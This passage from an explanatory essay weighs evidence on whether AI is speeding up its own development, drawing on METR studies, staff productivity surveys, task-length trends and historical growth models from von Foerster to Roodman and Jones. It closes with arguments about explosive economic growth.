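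In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, whom The News International describes as Google DeepMind's chief, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. He used the term to mean AI that helps build its successors, which does not require AI to work alone.

His remark does not necessarily contradict the October statement. AI could add a great deal of research effort and be a major cause of the gains while progress stays on the old trend, as it did in the chip industry when research staffs grew. The situation may also have changed between October and late November, since Google was releasing new models every few weeks.

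Google's steady trend and Anthropic's acceleration could also both be real. For example, if Google's models had always gained 15 points a year on some common scale, while Anthropic's gained 8 at first and then 15, Anthropic would have almost doubled its pace and would now be improving as fast as Google. This would fit METR's concern about a slow baseline, but nobody has published scores for both companies' internal models on the same scale.

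The companies may also differ in how well they use AI, or in how much of their work suits it. A 30% rise, the low end of METR's range, could easily go unnoticed amid the ordinary variation between one model and the next, so a company could honestly report that it had seen no significant speed-up. Neither company's result is necessarily typical of the industry.

### What developers feel and what trials measure

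Developers' impressions of how much AI speeds them up are unreliable, as METR found in a randomized trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut the time by 24%. With AI, they took 19% longer, but afterward they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

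This is strong evidence about those programmers and the tools of that time because assignment was random, but it is weak evidence about Anthropic in late 2026, where the models are far better and people have reorganized their work around them.

In February 2026 METR (2026) reported on a larger trial with newer tools. Tasks took about 18% less time with AI for programmers who had been in the first trial and 4% less for new recruits, though both results were also consistent with no effect. METR warned that these figures were hard to interpret. Some programmers did not submit tasks they were unwilling to do without AI, and some left tasks unfinished when they could not use it, including one who finished none of the tasks assigned without AI. The trial therefore probably missed much of the work on which AI helped most. Programmers who used AI agents also had trouble reporting their hours, because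 they did other things while the agents worked.

This kind of trial becomes harder to run as AI gets more useful, and surveys are much easier. METR's *Featured Research* summarizes a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimates were that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR says there are reasons to doubt figures of this size.

Anthropic's staff reported far larger gains. According to The Indian Express, those who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that with Claude Mythos 5. These numbers come from interviews and informal polls on Slack. The polls are unlikely to be more reliable than an earlier Anthropic survey that METR (2026) reviewed in May. METR found that the survey's sample was too small, its questions were too coarse and its framing was poor,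 and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as negative.

It is also unclear what a figure like 12 means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a demanding interpretation of an earlier claim of a fourfold gain, in which the company would be just as happy to give up its AI if its employees could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including in meetings and while thinking. According to the post, a gain that large is very unlikely. An employee might instead mean that AI finishes certain tasks 12 times as fast, or that it does many things nobody would otherwise have tried, which may be worth much less. The change between the polls is more useful than either figure alone, as long as people interpreted the question the same way both times.

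### What a count of code can show

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before. The company adds that this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, nevertheless argued in July that the figure implies a large gain. His claim, as summarized in METR's *Notes*, is that under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone make Anthropic's individual researchers more than twice as productive.

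An eightfold increase in code can have a much smaller effect on research. Suppose a researcher's output depends on code, with a weight of one-third, and on everything else, such as choosing experiments. Eight times as much code then doubles the output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. With a weight of one-half the gain is 2.8-fold, and with one-fifth it is 1.5-fold. If half of the new code is worthless, useful code has grown only fourfold, and the gain at a weight of one-third falls to 1.6-fold.

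The code must also be good enough to keep. The same notes describe a test in which project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed a popular benchmark's automatic checks. This problem affects Anthropic's figure less, because it counts code that the company accepted. But that code could still include programs that do the same job in more lines, or tools that somebody uses once.

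### From faster researchers to faster progress

AI research needs compute as well as labor, so even an accurate measure of researchers' productivity would not give the speed of AI progress. The table shows how total research effort changes if people work faster while compute stays fixed, assuming both matter equally at the start. The columns differ in how easily labor can replace compute.

| How much faster researchers work | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2.58 |
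|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.47 |
| 4 times | 1.60 | 2.00 | 2.31 |
| 12 times | 1.85 | 3.46 | 5.34 |

If progress is proportional to research effort, the staff's 12-fold estimate and METR's doubling can both be right only if labor is a poor substitute for compute. In that case, shown in the first column, extra speed could at most double research effort, so further gains from AI assistants would soon run out. If labor replaces compute more easily, the staff are exaggerating and the real productivity gain must be closer to threefold or fourfold, which would leave much more room for acceleration. The 2025 trial makes it easy to believe that the staff are exaggerating, but it cannot show by how much.

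### The trend in task length

Another approach is to measure what AI models can do rather than how researchers work. *METR Time Horizons*, a reanalysis of METR's data, finds that the time horizon of models released in 2024 and 2025 doubled about every three and a half months, compared with every seven months in the original trend. At that rate it grows more than tenfold a year, rather than just over threefold. The estimate depends on which models it includes, and the 131-day doubling that METR found for the period since 2023 falls between those two doubling times.

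The growth rate of AI models' time horizons is better established than their length. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was just under five hours, but the 95% interval ran from less than two hours to more than twenty. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A plausible error could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number does not affect how fast they grow.

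If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, who finished them sooner, those tasks would look shorter than they are. METR would then underestimate the newest models, and the true growth rate would be higher than its estimate.

A time horizon of four hours means that a task would take a person four hours, and the model usually finishes it much faster. People often misread the figure as the time a model can work alone, as METR (2026) explained in January. The test is also becoming less useful for the most advanced models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

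A steeper trend does not show that AI caused the speedup. Epoch AI tested four measures of AI ability by fitting several curves to part of the record and checking which best predicted the rest. Progress had sped up on three of the four, including task length and the general index, and reasoning models seemed to be the main reason. People could have invented reasoning models without help from AI. A speedup that follows a new method may also fade once developers have used up the method's easiest gains.

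### The NanoGPT speedrun

Public contests make it easier to see what causes progress. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight Nvidia chips. The first record, set in 2024, was 45 minutes, and by the end of 2025 the record was under three. Since the number and type of chips never change, the improvement must come from better methods and software.

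Each record comes with its code and a description of what changed, so METR could classify the contributions of people and AI agents. No company publishes a comparable history for its leading models. If agents began to find more of the improvements and records also fell faster, that would be good evidence of acceleration, although people may use AI without mentioning it.

The contest is less informative about developing the leading models. Each attempt takes minutes and costs little, so an agent can try hundreds of small changes and quickly see which ones work. A laboratory cannot do that with a training run that lasts three months.

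### What this means for the argument from money

METR's study weakens the simplest version of the argument, in which progress speeds up because companies increase their spending faster and faster. Anthropic's training compute kept growing, but a change in that growth rate does not explain why the models began to improve faster. If the estimate is right, most of the acceleration came from AI's contribution to the research.

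Money still buys the compute that this research depends on. Steady growth in compute contributed to both the old pace and the new one, and METR did not test what would have happened if that growth had stopped. Google DeepMind's explanation for Gemini 4 Argon also suggests that extra compute can still push a model above the trend.

Spending may also have contributed to the acceleration by paying for the chips that run AI assistants. Anthropic's internal use of Claude is now worth more at list prices than the company spends on staff, so it is in effect buying research labor with compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that is separate from the compute used to run assistants. METR saw figures for spending on AI agents, but its public findings don't show how much of the acceleration came from that spending. If a large part did, Anthropic would need to keep paying for more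 chips to keep accelerating, even if its training runs never grew any faster.

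## Whether the long record of growth points to a transition

METR's evidence of acceleration covers one company and less than three years. Other writers have looked for signs of a transition in estimates of world population and economic output, which go back thousands of years. Both grew faster and faster until the second half of the twentieth century.

### The curve that reached infinity in November 2026

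In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. They reasoned that animals in a crowded habitat mostly compete, but people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population might grow faster. Their best fit was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the population and t is the year. This is almost exactly the simple hyperbola, on which each doubling takes about half of the time that remains. The year 2026.87 works out as 13 November 2026. That day was a Friday, and the exact date was probably a joke, since the margin of error was five and a half years either way. But the fit was serious, with a typical error of only 7%.

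| Year | Population on the curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

For thirty years the curve, if anything, underestimated the population. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), it was more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections, and the population began to fall below it only in about 1993.

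The population growth *rate* showed the feedback loop weakening more than twenty years before the totals did. On a hyperbola the rate must keep rising, but it peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. By 1990 the curve required growth of 2.7% a year, and the real figure was below 2%.

### Why the loop broke

Von Foerster and his colleagues did not expect mass starvation, because technology had always kept up with population. They joked that their great-great-grandchildren would be squeezed to death instead. For most of history, better farming had meant that more children survived, and living standards hardly changed. But during the twentieth century, families in most of the world began to have fewer children and use the gains to live better.

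The three had called for a worldwide mechanism to cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. The rate is now slightly below that, although nobody built such a mechanism and only some governments, above all China's, forced births down.

The curve had depended on more output leading to more people, a condition the formula leaves out. No one could tell from two thousand years of good fit how long that condition would last. The same problem affects any forecast that extends a steep curve without explaining what keeps it steep.

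### Kremer's explanation

In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) explained why a population's growth rate would rise in proportion to its size. He assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something and that everyone can use an invention once it exists, so twice as many people produce twice as many useful ideas. He also assumed that technology limits how many people the land can feed. Better technology therefore leads to a larger population, which improves technology faster.

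His data go back a million years. They put population growth at about 0.04% a year between 10,000 BC and the year 1, 0.07% from then until 1600, and 2% in the 1960s. The doubling time therefore fell from about 1,900 years to 35.

The loop can continue even if ideas get harder to find. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, and land accounts for a third of output, the growth rate in Kremer's model rises with the two-thirds power of population. The formula still reaches infinity. Sevilla made the same point about AI in his reply to Thorstad.

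Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. By 1500 the most advanced technology was in Eurasia and Africa, which had the most people. The Americas came next, followed by Australia and then Tasmania. The theory predicts this order, but the comparison covers only a few regions, which also differed in climate and in the plants and animals people could domesticate.

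In Kremer's simplest estimate, population growth rises by about half a percentage point for each extra billion people. By that estimate, today's population of 8.2 billion should be growing by about 4% a year, but the actual rate is below 1%. Kremer had expected such a slowdown, because in a fuller version of his model people have fewer children once they are rich enough.

### Hanson's growth modes and Roodman's date

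*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes growth as a few periods, each with a steady rate, rather than a single accelerating curve. In a version from 2000, world output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and was moving toward a doubling every 6.3 years under industry. Growth in each new period was more than a hundred times as fast as in the one before. Another jump of that size would make output double every one to two weeks.

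This is a lot to infer from two jumps. Hanson also fitted the same data with a simple sum of four exponential terms, which implied a next doubling time of anywhere from 18 days to four years. Growth in the industrial mode has also been slower than in his preferred version, where the economy doubles every 6.3 years, or grows by almost 12% a year. The world economy still grows by about 3% a year.

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, returned to the single curve but added random shocks, such as plagues and wars. He used estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019, and hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. Infinite output was still almost certain in the model, with a median date of 2047, a 95% range of 16 years either side, and a one in 10⁶⁹ chance of never happening. That probability applies only within the model and doesn't measure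 how likely the model is to be right.

He illustrates the feedback with an economy that starts with one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In every generation, each input grows by the amount of the last generation's output. If technology stays fixed, output doubles each time, from 1 to 2, 4 and 8. If technology grows along with the other inputs, it multiplies the value of all of them, and output goes from 1 to 4, 36 and 1,764.

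The economy has fallen behind Roodman's curve, much as population fell behind von Foerster's. The line he extended to 2047 implies growth of 7% to 8% a year from 2019 to 2026, more than double the actual rate. The model also fits parts of the historical record poorly. Growth in the nineteenth century was faster than in at least 90% of his simulations, and growth since 1990 has been unusually slow and steady by the model's standards.

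Roodman does not expect infinite output. He takes the infinity as a sign that some factor the model leaves out will become decisive, such as the time people need to adopt inventions. When he added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, the boom ended in a collapse. He concludes that the human economy is unstable and could boom or collapse, which is more defensible than the date.

### Doubts about the ancient figures

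The early population estimates are very weak. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He found almost no evidence of hyperbolic growth before the Industrial Revolution, and thought a one-time jump in the growth rate explained the data at least as well.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that discarding the worst data removes only part of the case, because growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the figures are better. His post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output took. The first after the year 0 took 1,000 years, and the next ones took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. The 15-year doubling ended in 1975. The next took 20 years, and the one after that has taken longer.

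In a comment on Garfinkel's essay, Roodman estimated that a doubling of output raised the growth rate by a little under half, which is still enough for output to become infinite in a finite time. But he also found it plausible that growth speeds up in episodes, and that all of these episodes are over. The evidence for acceleration is therefore good between 1500 and 1975 but poor for earlier periods, and the evidence since 1975 points against it.

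### Machines in place of children

The slowdown may have a cause that AI could remove. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that one theory explains both the long acceleration and the past 150 years of steady growth in income per person in the richest countries. On this theory, more output led to more labor, capital and technology for 10,000 years. Once families began having fewer children as they grew richer, more output no longer led to more labor. Machines that could do people's work would restore that link, because a company with more money can buy more of them.

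The blog post *1960* (Alexander 2019) described this as a way to turn money into researchers. Raising and training a person takes about twenty years, while a factory can produce another machine in months. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that output could hardly double much faster than every 10 to 20 years without radical changes in fertility, but that this limit might not apply if machines replaced human labor.

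Automating production alone would greatly raise the growth rate, and automating research as well would make growth accelerate. Suppose machines do all the work, including building more machines. Every $100 of machines produces $50 of goods a year, of which the owners reinvest half, and $10 of machines wears out. The stock then grows by 15% a year and doubles in five years. That is far faster than any economy has sustained, but it is still exponential growth, because the rate stays constant. If research later doubles what each machine produces, growth rises to 40% a year, and continuing improvements would keep raising it. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of economists' models, reaches the same conclusion about both kinds of automation.

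World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* says explosive growth requires each dollar the economy spends on running AI to eventually return more than a dollar of output. Any profitable use of AI meets this test on a small scale. For growth to become explosive, the return must stay above a dollar as AI spreads from the tasks that suit it best to all the others.

The argument fixes the weakest point in von Foerster's curve, but only if AI can replace people in almost every kind of work. An AI that only writes software would enlarge one part of the workforce, while the rest of the economy would still depend on human births for its workers.

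### What economic data show

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of this change in US statistics. He argued that whether it happens depends mainly on how easily information technology can replace other inputs to production.

One of his tests uses the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Suppose capital and labor each receive half of income, and capital then grows tenfold while labor stays the same. If machines replace workers easily, with an elasticity of substitution of 2, capital's share rises to 76%. If they replace workers poorly, with an elasticity of 0.5, it falls to 9%, because labor has become the scarce input. A rising capital share is therefore a sign that machines might be able to drive growth by themselves.

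Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. According to a commenter in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of the paper, only two of the seven tests pointed toward a singularity, and those two implied it was more than a century away. The paper's final version appeared in 2021, before ChatGPT, so the results do not cover the technology now in dispute.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates the method with indicators based on his, including productivity growth, the capital share and the amount of capital per unit of output. The lab set rules in advance for how strongly each indicator points to a takeoff, which makes it harder to pick only the encouraging figures. It also expects interest rates to rise sharply in a real transition. The lab warns that such signs would be consistent with an explosion but would not prove that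 one was coming. A higher capital share, for example, could also result from weaker competition between companies.

In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon makes the best-known case for a lasting slowdown. He measured how much more the United States produced each year from the same labor and capital. This efficiency grew by 1.9% a year from 1920 to 1970 and by 0.6% from 1970 to 1994. Growth rose to 1.0% a year from 1994 to 2004, as companies adopted the internet, then fell to 0.4% from 2004 to 2014. Efficiency would double in 37 years at the 1920–1970 rate and in more than 170 years at the 2004–2014 rate.

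Gordon argues that inventions such as electric light and running water changed daily life in ways that can happen only once. His figures are good evidence that better computers did not bring steadily faster growth, but much weaker evidence about how growth would respond to machines that can do research, which no earlier period had.

Some have claimed a revival since then. Fortune (2026) quoted Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, who noted that output in the information and communication industries rose in the third quarter of 2025 even though employment fell. He concluded that AI was contributing a lot to productivity. But these industries are the most likely to benefit early, and they employ only a small part of the workforce.

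Building data centers also adds to measured output, but that is weak evidence of a transition. National accounts count new buildings and equipment as investment and subtract anything imported, such as chips made in Taiwan. Measured output would be about the same even if the data centers turned out to be useless. The loop Davidson describes would have to show up in productivity.

### Tasks that hold back the rest

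Charles Jones, whose growth model most of these arguments use, gives a reason why productivity might respond slowly even to very capable AI. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), he and Christopher Tonetti treat the economy as a set of tasks that all depend on one another. A few tasks that improve slowly, which they call "weak links", can then hold back everything else.

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and machines take over half of the economy's work at no cost and in unlimited amounts, output would only double. It would quadruple if all the people who had done that work moved into the other half, but it would remain finite because people would still have to do the remaining tasks.

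Jones and Tonetti fitted their model, which includes automated research, to past automation. In the model, growth accelerates over the next 75 years, but very slowly. Output is 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060.

The result depends on future automation resembling the past, when machines took over tasks one at a time over decades. A system that learned most remaining tasks within a few years would remove the weak links much faster. O'Neill and colleagues find that this assumption explains most of the difference between published growth forecasts, so AI researchers and economists disagree mostly about the technology rather than about how an economy would respond to it. AI researchers who predict explosive growth assume human-level AI, whereas most economists do not, and the lowest forecasts consider only what models about as capable as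 GPT-4 can do.

### Normal technology and the delay in the data

Some critics think society would respond slowly even if the technology improved quickly. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his coauthor Sayash Kapoor call this view "AI as normal technology", though they expect AI to matter as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to machine learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) argued that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

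He divides the process into four stages: models gain new abilities, companies build products that use them, the first users learn how to work with those products, and finally organizations restructure around the technology. He expects the last stage to take decades, and thinks it has hardly begun even in software engineering, where people adopted AI early.

His example is the electrification of factories. Steam-powered factories had one huge engine that drove every machine through belts and shafts. At first, owners replaced the engine with an electric one and gained little. The large gains came when they put power wherever they needed it and rearranged the whole factory around the assembly line, a change that took about 40 years and also required new training, hiring practices and labor laws.

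The comparison is persuasive about institutions but less so about speed. An electric motor could not help redesign the factory, but AI can help write new software, plan changes and train staff. Some effects also need no reorganization, since an agent that can break into computer networks is dangerous as soon as someone runs it. Narayanan himself says his framework applies unless something like recursive self-improvement breaks with the past. His argument therefore counts more against a sudden transformation of society than against sudden progress inside a laboratory.

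People who think a singularity is approaching reply that economic data lag behind what AI can do. This happened with computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and US productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson have since described a "productivity J-curve", in which firms adopting a new technology spend heavily on training and reorganization that the statistics do not count as investment. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first and too high later, when the benefits arrive.

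The leading AI developers are also too small to have much effect on total output. Their combined revenue of about $100 billion a year is roughly 0.1% of world output. If it grew fivefold every year and replaced no other output, it would add 0.4 percentage points to world growth in the first year, 2 in the second and 10 in the third. National statistics would show little until about a year before the change became enormous, so weak growth today does not rule out an explosion that starts in the laboratories. But revenue could grow that fast only if customers found uses for AI just as quickly, and Narayanan expects finding them to take decades.
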